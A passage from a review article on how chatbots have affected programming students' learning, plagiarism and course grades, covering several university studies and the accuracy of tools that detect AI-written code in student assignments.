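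Plagiarism rose only modestly after ChatGPT arrived, by 0.43 standard deviations. Students' scores on unsupervised quizzes also exceeded their scores on supervised exams with almost the same structure by a wider margin than before. The source of the answers changed more. In spring, marked answers contained more comments and fewer print statements and test lines than in autumn, and ChatGPT's answers differed from those on the answer sites in the same way. Advanced features also became more common, but the two sources used them about equally, so that change remains unexplained. Most likely, students who would have copied from Chegg copied from ChatGPT instead.

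To relate copying to learning, Chen and colleagues fitted an equation to each semester:

final exam = *α* + *β* × first exam − *γ* × plagiarism ratio

The plagiarism ratio is the share of a student's homework programs, between the first exam and the final, that had any marker. The equation includes the first exam score in order to compare students who started at a similar level. *γ* is the number of points by which the predicted final exam score falls as the ratio rises from zero to one. It was 47 in autumn and 36 in spring. A 25-percentage-point increase in the ratio therefore predicts a final exam score about 12 points lower in autumn and 9 points lower in spring, which Chen and colleagues summarise as roughly 10%.

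The difference between the semesters could easily be chance, so the study gives no reason to think that copying from ChatGPT was worse for students than copying from Chegg. Chen and colleagues warn that *γ* is probably too high because the markers miss some copying.

### Ten semesters at Carnegie Mellon

The Illinois data end in spring 2023. *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, from autumn 2020 to spring 2025, in a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University taken almost entirely by graduate students. The study follows one task that stayed essentially the same throughout, in which students write a program to find the most influential users in Twitter data. A good solution needs as few as 40 new lines of code. The course bans AI for this work and lets students resubmit to an autograder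 as often as they like. The data include 2,066 submissions from 721 enrolments.

From autumn 2022 to spring 2025, the median number of submissions per student rose by 50%, the median number of lines changed per submission rose by 300%, and final programs got longer. This fits language models' tendency to rewrite code they weren't asked to change. Each resubmission also raised the score by less than before. Nearly all students still ended with full marks on the task, so their grades didn't reflect the change in how they worked.

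Elsewhere in the course, marks for individual projects fell slightly, while marks for the team project went up. Students who changed more lines per submission did a little worse on individual projects, but the correlation was only −0.16, so lines changed accounted for less than 3% of the variation in marks. The correlation also existed before ChatGPT. It may only reflect that students who rewrite their whole program between attempts, with or without AI, tend to be less sure of what they are doing.

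Zhang and colleagues do not know which students used AI. Because the task was the same every year, students may also have passed working solutions on to the next year's class. The study is good evidence that students' working habits changed when chatbots became available, but weak evidence about what they learned.

### Why correlations cannot settle the cause

Suppose a class has 100 strong students, who will score 80 on the exam, and 100 weak ones, who will score 50. Suppose also that copying homework has no effect on anyone's score. If 20 of the strong students copy and 60 of the weak ones do, the copiers average 57.5 and the others average 70. A researcher would find a gap of 12.5 points, all of it due to who chose to copy.

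Weaker students seem to use AI more. Poitras and colleagues, cited by Shen and Tamkin, found this over a semester of a computing course. Illinois reduced the problem by taking the first exam into account, but one early exam measures ability imperfectly and cannot account for what happens afterwards. A student who falls ill or takes on extra shifts in week eight may copy more and do worse on the final.

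Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides who gets AI. The two groups then have roughly equal numbers of strong, weak, tired and busy students, so a difference in later scores that is too large for chance must come from access to AI. These experiments are less realistic, though, because researchers can assign students to use ChatGPT for half an hour but can hardly assign them to cheat for a term.

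### Experiments with and without AI

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to ordinary homework. Computing undergraduates in Sydney had 30 minutes to write three short programs in C. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. Immediately afterwards, and again 48 hours later, all the students answered ten open questions about general concepts and details of their own solutions, without seeing their code. The markers did not know who had used AI.

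| 55 students analysed | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programs | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

A teacher grading only the programs would score the ChatGPT group 20 points higher, but those students remembered less of the code they had handed in. After two days, 41% of them could not recall a single line of it, compared with 4% of the others. The gap in recall did not widen over those two days, so the ChatGPT group had taken in less to begin with and did not forget faster. They had also spent less time on the work, an average of 16 minutes compared with 24, which may partly explain why they took in less.

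The experiment shows that students with ChatGPT took in less from that half hour, but not how much worse they would do on an exam at the end of term. People remember what they typed themselves, but being able to recall a line of code doesn't mean they can program. No one in the experiment had to write a new program unaided.

Shen and Tamkin's trial tested understanding more directly. They ran it through a research fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no obvious interest in an unfavourable result. The 52 participants, mostly junior software developers, had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

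In Anthropic's published summary, people with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%. The widely quoted "17% lower" therefore means 17 percentage points, or about a quarter lower in relative terms. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. People with AI finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

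Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used AI | Number | Average time (min) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
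| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. The first and last rows are the biggest problem for anyone who marks code. The AI wrote the program in both, so the submissions would look much alike, but the average quiz score was 39% in the first and 86% in the last.

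The study randomly assigned access to AI, but participants chose how to use it. Those who asked about concepts might have scored well anyway, which is the same problem as in the correlational studies. The groups are also tiny, and Anthropic says that comparing them does not establish a causal link.

Two smaller experiments had more mixed results. *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports one at McGill University, in which 24 students watched a video about a programming technique and then applied it, half of them with ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised scores on the task, especially for beginners, but did not consistently improve understanding. Students with ChatGPT learned less if they relied on it heavily or barely used it. Each combination of experience level and ChatGPT access had only six students, so this is weak evidence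 at best.

Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver (2025), in *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming*, had 27 CS1 students in Alabama do one assignment with ChatGPT and another without. They report better code with ChatGPT on both assignments, and better answers about concepts on one topic but not the other. The study is weak evidence on whether ChatGPT helps or harms learning, because the students chose their own sections rather than being randomly assigned, and because the published numbers are hard to reconcile with the text. On the second assignment, the group without ChatGPT has the higher average for correctness, 2.5 against 1.2.

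### Studies that found no harm, or a benefit

Other studies have found no significant harm to learning, at least on average. Bergh and colleagues cite an early trial with Python beginners in which AI improved scores on the tasks but made no significant difference to what students retained, either immediately or a week later. A meta-analysis by Alanazi and colleagues found that students with AI finished tasks faster and scored higher on them, but had no significant advantage in learning. Some studies have found benefits. In one described by Bergh and colleagues, students with ChatGPT outscored a control group on computational thinking. Zhang and colleagues cite a semester-long study by Lyu and colleagues that reported gains when a chatbot acted as a tutor.

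These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tools differed. A tutor that gives explanations leaves the student to write the program, whereas the assistants in Sydney and in Shen and Tamkin's trial would write the whole program if asked.

Students in the CS1 course that allowed AI reportedly learned as much as those in earlier semesters. But the course had also started interviewing students about their code and moved to a flipped classroom, where students study the material at home and practise in class. Either change could have offset some harm from AI. The interviews gave students a reason to understand any code they had pasted.

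Lepp's results from Tartu are harder to reconcile with Shen and Tamkin's. Students who reported using AI more did slightly worse in the tests that banned it, with correlations of around −0.16 to −0.18 for generating code. But when Lepp sorted students into five groups by their habits, the groups' scores did not differ significantly. One group of 32 used AI heavily for explanations and finding errors but seldom for code, which Lepp labels "smart" use, and did no better than the rest. If styles of use mattered as much as Shen and Tamkin's table suggests, this group should have had some advantage. However, Lepp relied on what students remembered of their own habits in week 11, and students who generate code and students who study it may describe themselves in the same way.

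Outside university courses, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly. The exception was users who had been on teams for the ICPC or IOI, the leading contests for university and school students, which ban AI. The paper's explanation is that people who let AI replace their practice rarely qualify, while people who use it to practise better do, so the exception may reflect who qualifies rather than what the contests teach. Programmers who produce the same program with AI can therefore differ widely in what they could write without it.

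## What has happened to course grades

If students hand in better programs without becoming better programmers, grades should rise in courses that rely on homework and stay level or fall in courses that rely on exams. University records support the first prediction fairly well, but nearly all of that evidence comes from courses that set essays, not code. Evidence for the second prediction comes mostly from a few courses that made the news for their bad results, and ten years of exam results from Norway do not fit it.

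### A Texas university before and after ChatGPT

The clearest evidence that grades have risen comes from Texas, where state law requires public universities to post their syllabuses online. One large university there also publishes the letter-grade counts for each class. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied the 319 courses at that university that ran every autumn from 2018 to 2025 with more than 20 students each time. The courses span 84 departments and had 507,076 enrolments, counting students once for each course they took.

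Grades at American universities were rising long before ChatGPT. At Harvard, as Chirikov notes, the share of A grades went from 24% in 2005 to 60% in 2025. Simply comparing grades before and after ChatGPT would therefore not show much, so Chirikov asked whether grades rose more in courses whose tasks AI does well. Chirikov used a language model to list the tasks in each course's autumn 2022 syllabus, such as "write essay" or "present findings". A course's exposure is the share of these tasks that involve writing or coding, from 0 to 1. The university published the syllabuses in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so teachers could not have chosen the tasks in response to it.

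Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of As rises from 40% to 42% in a course with no writing or coding, and from 40% to 55% in a course with nothing else. The method assumes that without ChatGPT the second course would also have gained 2 points, and attributes the other 13 to AI. To use all 319 courses at once, Chirikov fitted an equation to the results of each course in each year:

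share of As = *α* + *λ* + *β* × after × exposure + *ε*

- *α* is a separate constant for each course, which absorbs lasting differences such as a lenient marking tradition.
- *λ* is a separate constant for each year, which absorbs whatever moved all courses together.
- "After" is 0 up to 2022 and 1 from 2023.
- *β* is the extra change after ChatGPT in a course with an exposure of 1, compared with a course with an exposure of 0.
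- *ε* is whatever the equation leaves unexplained in that course and year.

Chirikov ran the same equation for other outcomes, including grade point average (GPA), which counts an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

| Outcome | *β* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPA, in points | +0.12 | 0.05 |
| A grades, as a share of all grades | +0.13 | 0.03 |
| A− grades, likewise | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| B+ grades, likewise | −0.03 | 0.01 |
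| D and F grades together, likewise | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Most of the change was at the top, where As replaced A− and B+ grades. The share of D and F grades did not change by more than chance could explain. Between 2018 and 2022, grades in more and less exposed courses had moved roughly in parallel, as the method requires.

### How large an effect of 0.13 is

Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* (2026) reported that the number of A grades in certain courses had risen by nearly a third. This figure is the 13 points divided by the 44% of grades that were As in 2022. But *β* compares a course with no writing or coding to one made up entirely of writing or coding, and few real courses come close to the latter. The average exposure was 0.24, and three quarters of the courses were at about 0.36 or below.

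For a course of average exposure, the estimate implies an increase in the share of As of 0.13 × 0.24, or about 3 percentage points. In a class of 100, about three more students get an A than would in a course with no writing or coding. The same calculation for GPA gives an increase of 0.03 points, which is small compared with the 0.33 points between an A− and an A. Three extra As per hundred students is still a noticeable change, given that the share of As in the average course rose by just under 4 percentage points between autumn 2022 and autumn 2025.

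The study provides much less evidence about programming. Only 21 of the courses (6.6%) had any coding tasks, and coding never made up more than 39% of a course's tasks. When Chirikov counted coding tasks alone, the estimate was 0.03 with a standard error of 0.13. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.28, which is compatible with a large fall in As, no change, or a rise twice as big as the main result. Counting writing tasks alone gives 0.13, the same as the main result.

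The measure also works poorly for programming courses because it counts similar tasks only once. A two-page essay and a five-page essay count as one task, and twelve weekly programs probably would too. A CS1 course graded mostly on homework programs could therefore get a low exposure score. The Texas result is a finding about essays, and Chirikov's data do not establish the same for code, though it is reasonable to expect it, since chatbots score at least as well on first-year programming homework as most students do.

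### Homework-heavy courses

Grades in exposed courses might also have risen because AI helped students learn, or because stronger students had started to choose those courses. Chirikov tried to rule out these explanations by splitting the courses according to the share of the grade that came from take-home work, which had a median of 30%.

In courses where homework's weight in the grade was at or below the median, the estimate for the share of As was 0.02, which could easily be chance. In courses above the median, it was 0.16 higher, or about 0.18. At average exposure, these estimates imply that the share of As rose by around 4 percentage points in the homework-heavy courses and by less than half a point in the others. Chirikov argues that students who had learned more, or who were stronger to begin with, would also do better in exams, so grades would rise however much homework counted. If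 AI is doing the work, grades should rise mainly where students work unobserved, which is the pattern in these results.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't account for grading on a curve. Some teachers give a fixed share of the class each grade, so grades in their courses cannot rise however much students learn. If exam-heavy courses use curves more often, the difference that Chirikov found would partly reflect marking rules. The result also depends on the outcome measured. For GPA, the extra effect in homework-heavy courses was 0.13 with a standard error of 0.10, too uncertain to tell from zero.

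Chirikov also ran a check with oral presentations, which AI cannot give for a student. ChatGPT should not have raised grades in courses with more presentations, and the estimated effect on the share of As was not significantly different from zero (0.06, with a standard error of 0.09). But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for writing and coding.

### Israel and the American Midwest

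*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) sorts courses by how they assess students instead of by task. It uses grades from a leading Israeli university for the four years before ChatGPT's release and the two years after. A course counted as AI-compatible if at least 40% of the grade came from coursework or exams done at home, or from presentations, and as AI-incompatible if at most 10% did. The sample included about 37,000 students in 5,700 courses.

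In Israel, grades in AI-compatible courses rose by 0.97 points out of 100 relative to other courses in the first year, and by 1.48 in the second. The chance of failing fell by about 30%, so the weakest students gained most. In Texas, the change was among students who were already close to an A. There was little room for improvement among weak students there, because only 3% of grades in 2022 were Ds or Fs.

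The two kinds of Israeli course also differ in size and subject. AI-compatible courses averaged 36 students and were more often in the humanities, while AI-incompatible courses averaged 78 and were more often in agriculture and the natural sciences. When Hausman and colleagues matched each AI-compatible course with a similar AI-incompatible one, the gain shrank to between 0.6 and 0.8 points in the first year and to between 0.5 and 0.7 in the second, though the second-year gain could be due to chance. In science and engineering, the estimated gains were 1.3 points in both years, but with standard errors of almost one point. Courses that grade on a curve had no significant gain, so the gap in Chirikov's argument is not just hypothetical.

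A third study, *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found no clear effect on grades. It covers 1,391 courses and about 1.2 million enrolments at a public university in the US Midwest. It measures each course's exposure to AI as the share of the 2019 course grade that came from unsupervised work.

The study's main difficulty is that the pandemic came just before ChatGPT. Courses moved online, exams became take-home, and grades in homework-heavy courses fell relative to those in other courses. Whether grades in the homework-heavy courses have risen since depends on the starting point. If the pandemic's effects had worn off by 2023, the right comparison is with the years before 2020. If they persisted, it is with the pandemic years. The study reports both comparisons alongside the Texas result.

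| Change in GPA as exposure goes from 0 to 1 | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Midwest, if pandemic effects had ended | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| Midwest, if pandemic effects persisted | 0.07 | 0.024 |

The true value for the Midwest probably lies between its two estimates. Neither differs from the Texas estimate by more than chance could explain, although the two universities' exposure scales differ. Excluding autumn 2020 barely changed Chirikov's result, and the estimate for the share of As was still 0.11 in data that began in 2021. But 2021 was also a pandemic year, so these checks do not settle whether the pandemic affected the result.

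The disagreement is therefore smaller than the abstracts suggest. Chirikov writes about grades losing their value as information, and the Midwest study says its findings should temper concerns, but both sets of results are consistent with a small rise. In the Midwest study, grades in the same courses averaged 0.14 points higher after ChatGPT than before the pandemic, from all causes combined. The largest AI effect consistent with the data would add about 0.06 points in a course of average exposure. The study's syllabus archive includes no computer science courses, so none of the three studies measures the effect on coding courses with any precision.

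### Failures at Berkeley

News from individual computing courses points the other way. The College Fix's *Number of students failing UC Berkeley computer science, engineering classes 'soars'*, relaying a report in the student newspaper The Daily Californian, gives failure rates for two introductory courses in spring 2026. The rate was 35% in CS 10, which is for students with little experience of computing, and just under 11% in CS 61A, an introduction to programming. The department's guidelines expect about 7% of students in such courses to get a D or an F, so the share of Fs alone in CS 10 was about five times the share expected for both grades combined.

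Dan Garcia, who taught both courses, blames AI for two reasons. Staff caught close to 30 students cheating on take-home exams, which Garcia attributes to AI, and Garcia thinks that students who had relied on AI during the term were not ready for the exams. An F for a poor exam is evidence about skill, but a student who gets an F as a penalty for cheating may or may not be able to program. The published figures do not separate the two kinds of F or give class sizes, so readers cannot tell how many of the Fs were penalties.

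Another explanation is weak mathematics. Gireeja Ranade, who taught a course on optimisation that semester, found many students struggling with linear algebra, a subject they should already have known. Garcia and Ranade have both signed a letter asking the University of California to use standardised admissions tests again, mainly because of poor preparation in mathematics, so they have taken a public position on the question, though they may still be right. Weak mathematics explains trouble in an optimisation course better than it explains a 35% failure rate among beginners in computing. AI may also have caused some of the weakness in mathematics, since one student told Ranade that their linear algebra class had allowed AI in both homework and exams.

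Understaffing could also raise failure rates, because students in a crowded course get less help, but the professors' accounts give little support for this explanation. Ranade saw very few students in office hours despite urging them to come, and sometimes no one came to Garcia's. Students may have been asking a chatbot instead, or may have lost interest in the course.

Berkeley's numbers come from one semester and made the news because they were unusual. Courses where the failure rate stayed the same did not get an article, so Berkeley's numbers are a poor basis for estimating how common the pattern is. They are still a good reason to look for it elsewhere.

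### Confessions and penalties at Chicago

The University of Chicago's introductory Python course, CMSC 14100, has had disputes two autumns in a row. According to the student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon, instructors delayed the grades for autumn 2025 and wrote to students about low exam scores and heavy use of ChatGPT on homework. The final exam average was 79 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 17.

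An average of 79 does not look low by itself. The instructors were concerned that homework marks were high while exam marks were lower. Determining whether AI had widened this gap would require both averages for several years. The Maroon could not get homework averages over time, and the professors declined to comment.

Just before finals the previous autumn, Anne Rogers, who then taught the course, offered students the chance to report their own AI use. Students who came forward lost one letter grade on each homework assignment they named. Those who did not, but whom Rogers suspected, faced a formal accusation, which could end in failing the course. Two students who had handed in code from the same chatbot could therefore get quite different grades, depending on whether they confessed and whether Rogers suspected them.

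Differences in how departments enforce rules on AI use complicate any comparison of grades over time. If one department penalizes AI use and another ignores it, the first may report falling grades and the second rising ones, even if their students behave the same way.

### How AI can raise grades in one course and lower them in another

Even without penalties for using it, AI can raise grades in one course and lower them in another if the courses weight homework and exams differently. A student who would have earned 70 on homework and 50 on the exam without AI might get 100 on homework with it but, having practised less, score 30 on the exam.

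| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 70 | 100 |
| Exam | 50 | 30 |
| Final mark if homework counts for 70% | 64 | 79 |
| Final mark if homework counts for 20% | 54 | 44 |

The student knows less in both courses. In the first, the final mark goes up by 15 points, and in the second it drops by 10, from a pass to a fail if the pass mark is 50. In general, if homework makes up a fraction *w* of the grade, AI raises the final mark when

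*w* × (gain on homework) > (1 − *w*) × (loss on exam)

If homework scores rise by 30 points and exam scores fall by 20, the course grade still rises whenever homework counts for more than 40% of it. The 20-point drop is an assumption, and a large one, though the Illinois plagiarism study predicted an even larger gap on the final exam between students who copied all their homework and students who copied none.

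So the As in Texas and the Fs at Berkeley could have the same cause. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes a very high average on a take-home exam and a very low one on an in-person exam in the same economics class at Brown University. The Israeli data show a weaker version of this pattern. Students who had AI available in their first-year courses went on to score 0.9 points higher in AI-compatible courses and 0.5 points lower in AI-incompatible ones, but the drop was small enough to be chance.

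The Texas data give little support to the idea that AI has badly damaged students' preparation. If it had, AI-exposed courses that rely on exams should have had more Ds and Fs after 2022. Chirikov's estimate of the change is −0.004, with a standard error of 0.01. Grading curves could be hiding a fall in what students know, and the exams in these courses were mostly not about code. Still, a general collapse in exam performance should have shown up to some extent in half a million grades.

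### Courses where grades did not move

The longest record from a programming course comes from the Western Norway University of Applied Sciences, where the grade in the first-semester Java course depends entirely on a four-hour closed-book exam. The exam consists mostly of small programming tasks, and students type their code into a basic editor that cannot run it. Kristensen and Høyland compared results from 2015 to 2024 in *Introducing Coding Co-pilots in an Introductory Programming Course*. The topics and the difficulty of the exam stayed much the same over those years, apart from an open-book exam at home in 2020.

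The study found no consistent decline in grades after 2022, and in 2024 they improved slightly, with more As and Bs and fewer of every lower grade. Yet in a survey during a lecture that autumn, 31% of the students said they used AI a lot in the course and another 44% said they used it occasionally.

Norwegian schools began teaching programming under a reform in 2020, so students who arrived from 2023 onwards may have known more to begin with. Kristensen and Høyland point out that this could have offset some harm from AI. The grading scheme may matter too. Students there must get their assignments approved before they can sit the exam, but the assignments carry no marks, so a polished AI-written program gets them only approval. There was no decline in this course, but there could be one in courses where students can earn marks by copying homework.

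Exam scores also held up in the CS1 course that began allowing AI and interviewing students about their code. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* compares the scores with those from two earlier semesters. Scores on the first exam were about 2% higher, and scores on the second were between 0.15% lower and 1.8% higher. All the differences could be due to chance.

Homework marks and final grades stayed level in a beginners' Python course at a national university in Japan after the course began giving students a chatbot. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three years of classes that had the chatbot with an earlier class from before AI use had spread there.

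| Class | Students | Average assignment score (of 100) | Average final grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023, no AI provided | 39 | 96.50 | 4.17 |
| 2023, with AI | 62 | 96.28 | 4.28 |
| 2024, with AI | 126 | 98.18 | 4.04 |
| 2025, with AI | 60 | 98.43 | 4.30 |

Over the same three years, the share of students who said they actively used AI when they started the course rose from 37% to 92%. The scores did not change significantly, and Ma and colleagues conclude that access to AI made little difference to performance that a teacher can observe.

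But the average mark could have risen by at most 3.5 points. It was already 96.5 before AI, because students could resubmit until their program passed all the tests, and could ask teaching assistants or classmates for help. With only 39 students in the first class, a rise of less than about 3 points could be chance, so the study could have detected an effect of AI only if nearly everyone had got full marks. The Carnegie Mellon task had the same problem, since nearly everyone got full marks on it.

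Many programming courses have homework marks like these, so AI can change how students get their marks without affecting the average much. As Chirikov told Times Higher Education, "if grades stay flat, that does not mean assessment is valid".

Average grades can stay flat even if different kinds of students start earning the good ones. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* checked for this using scores on the SAT and ACT, the American admissions tests. Before the pandemic, a student with 100 more SAT points than a classmate earned, on average, a grade 0.21 points higher in the same course. If AI let weak students match strong ones on homework, this link should have weakened most in homework-heavy courses. It weakened somewhat everywhere, but no more in those courses than in others, and the data rule out an additional decline of more than about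 a sixth.

Hausman and colleagues reached a different conclusion in Israel, where students' rankings in AI-compatible and AI-incompatible courses agreed less after ChatGPT was released. The two tests measure different things. Admissions scores reflect school mathematics and reading from before university, and a student can have high scores and still be unable to write a loop. A more direct test for a programming course would compare each student's homework marks with their supervised exam marks, year by year. Most departments already have both sets of marks, but these large studies used final grades, which combine the two.

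## Detecting AI-written code from the code itself

A gap between homework and exam marks can show a department that homework marks have become a poor measure of what students can do, but not which programs an AI system wrote. Many teachers try to identify those programs with a detector, a tool that estimates from the finished code whether an AI system produced it. Detectors trained on a course's own assignments have scored close to 100% in tests on those assignments, but under other conditions some have done little better than chance.

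### Comparing students' programs with each other

The oldest method in common use looks for copying between classmates. MOSS (Measure Of Software Similarity) is a free service that dates from 1994. A teacher uploads the whole class's programs, and MOSS lists the pairs with the most code in common and highlights the matching passages.

According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, MOSS first removes all whitespace and punctuation, so differences in layout don't matter. It then cuts the remaining text into short overlapping strings, converts each string to a number, and keeps a selection of those numbers as the program's fingerprint. Two programs that share a long passage will have several numbers in common, even if the rest of the code is different. Teachers can set MOSS to ignore code they handed out.

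*A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, Stanford's web page for MOSS, warns that MOSS scores do not prove plagiarism. MOSS can find that two programs are alike but not why, so a person still has to read the highlighted code and decide whether it was plagiarized.

MOSS catches AI-written code only when two students hand in nearly the same answer. Chatbots' output is partly random, so students who paste in the same task often get different programs. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) report in *Argus* that MOSS found only two or three suspicious pairs per assignment in a C course at Purdue University in spring 2026. That was far fewer than in earlier years, although 584 students took the first midterm and other evidence pointed to widespread use of AI.

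*Using pseudo-AI submissions for detecting AI-generated code* (2025) proposes adapting the method by having the teacher generate some AI solutions and compare students' code with them. Gacek's *An Embedding-Based Approach for Identifying LLM-Generated Code in Student Assignments* makes this comparison using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar programs get similar lists.

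*The Clash of Codes* (Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino, 2026) used AI solutions to compare 1,614 submissions from the 2022 and 2024 classes of a beginners' Python course. It found a shift from copying classmates towards code that resembles AI output. The 2022 class is an important baseline because a student who solves a simple task correctly without help will often write something close to a chatbot's solution.

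### Scoring how predictable the code is

Statistical detectors do not need other programs for comparison. They rely on the way language models write, one token at a time, where a token is a word, a symbol or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. A detector can run a finished program through such a model and record the probability of each token that actually appears. It then combines these into a score, most often the perplexity:

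perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability the model assigned to one token given the tokens before it. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 10 if every token had a probability of one tenth. The detector flags programs with low perplexity, on the assumption that AI systems pick likely tokens more consistently than people do.

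Most tokens in a program are easy to predict whoever wrote it, so some methods use only the least predictable ones. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (Maity, Belbachir and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tokens by probability, averages the logarithms of the ten lowest probabilities, and compares the result with a threshold. Researchers originally designed this score to test whether a text was in a model's training data, not whether a model wrote it.

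All these scores assume that human writing is less predictable than AI writing. This is less true of code than of prose, because a programming language's rules and standard idioms make human code predictable too. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024) found that perplexity generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of code than other methods did, but had limited accuracy. The study concludes that perplexity is unsuitable for high-level languages, which include Python, the language used in many first courses.

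### Training a detector on labelled examples

Developers train a detector by collecting programs already known to be written by a human or by AI, then fitting a model to separate the two groups. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of input for such a model. One is a set of style and structure features that a person can also see, such as spacing. The other is embeddings, numerical representations of the code that may capture more but give a teacher less to look at when deciding whether a flag makes sense.

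*Detecting AI Generated Code in Introductory Programming Courses* describes a detector that Ramachandra, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) trained for their own CS1 course at the University of California, Riverside. In that course, 10–15% of the roughly 350 students had already been cited for misconduct involving code copied from language models. The researchers took thousands of C++ programs submitted by students and generated an equal number of AI solutions to the same assignments.

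In *LLM-Based Explainable Detection of LLM-Generated Code in Python Programming Courses* (2026), Baek, Yamazaki and colleagues at the University of Tokyo trained language models to label whether a program was AI-written and explain the label. Instructors checked both the labels and the explanations. An explanation gives a teacher something to examine, but a fluent explanation of a wrong label could make a false accusation more convincing.

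### Checking for features the course has not taught

If a class has learned only basic loops by week three, a program that uses pointers stands out. Style checks automatically look for code that differs from what the class has been taught. The four markers in the Illinois plagiarism study were a simple version of such a check.

Vahid, Pang and Denzler (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Metrics for Programming Cheat Detection*, describe a fuller tool, also from Riverside. For each programming language, they define about 20 features of the class's style, such as how students name variables, how far they indent, where they declare variables and which constructs they have learned. The tool counts departures from that style in each student's programs, and the teacher can give some departures more weight. For example, the Riverside course forbids using square brackets to access a list item, so a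 bracket used that way can count as five anomalies instead of one.

Over three terms with about 300 students in total, Vahid and colleagues penalised 30 for serious cheating, and all 30 admitted it. Style anomalies supplied the most compelling evidence in most cases, because the students often could not explain the techniques in their own programs. In a few other cases the student had programmed before and explained the code easily. So the teachers owed their good record partly to talking with students before accusing them. The record also leaves open how many cheats they missed. (Vahid also works for zyBooks, the company whose autograder the course used.)

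Racovan and colleagues cite a study by Denzler and others in which style checks flagged 44% of ChatGPT's programs. The same study found high anomaly counts in 26% of the submissions from a recent class, but that figure includes both AI-written code and work by students who knew more than the course had taught. The checks can also detect less as a course goes on, because fewer features remain untaught.

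### Why short programs leave little signal

One exercise in a first-year engineering course at the University of Auckland asks for a C function that reads a list of numbers up to the first zero. The function must return 1 if more of them are positive, −1 if more are negative, and 0 if the counts are equal. The task fixes the function's name, input and three possible results, so students can choose little beyond the variable names, the type of loop and the layout. Their answers averaged 390 characters, according to *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (Leinonen and Denny, 2026).

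Each free choice gives a detector a little evidence. If an AI system is 1.2 times as likely as a student to make a typical choice, and the choices are independent, five of them multiply the odds of AI authorship by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, which is far too little for an accusation. Fifty would multiply the odds by about 9,100. Real choices are not independent, so the evidence builds up more slowly, but a program with five choices still provides less evidence than one with fifty.

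Similarity tools have the same difficulty. Vahid and colleagues treat a 90% match between two students' code as suspicious only on tasks that allow varied solutions. They exclude any task where more than half the class matches another student that closely, since most of the class is probably not cheating. But their CS1 course, like many others, assigns many small programs, the kind of work AI systems do best.

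### What the tests found

Studies usually report a detector's performance as an F1 score or an AUC. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that AI wrote, with recall (also called the detection rate), the share of AI-written programs that the detector flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that flags 98 of 100 AI programs and 2 of 100 human ones has a precision and recall of 0.98, and therefore an F1 of 0.98.

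AUC stands for area under the curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold for flagging a program is lowered. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI-written program scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The early results were poor. For *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code*, Pan, Shin and colleagues (2024) collected human solutions to 5,069 Python problems from public sources and had ChatGPT solve the same problems. They then ran five detectors built for ordinary text.

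| Detector | ChatGPT's code flagged | Human code flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0.2% | 0.7% | 50% |
| GPT-2 Detector | 9.6% | 8.7% | 50% |
| GLTR | 36.2% | 35.4% | 50% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 72.4% | 49% |
| Sapling | 73.3% | 52.2% | 61% |

GPTZero labeled almost all the code as human-written, and DetectGPT flagged most programs as AI-written whether a human or an AI had written them. Only Sapling distinguished human code from AI code at all, and it wrongly flagged more than half of the human code.

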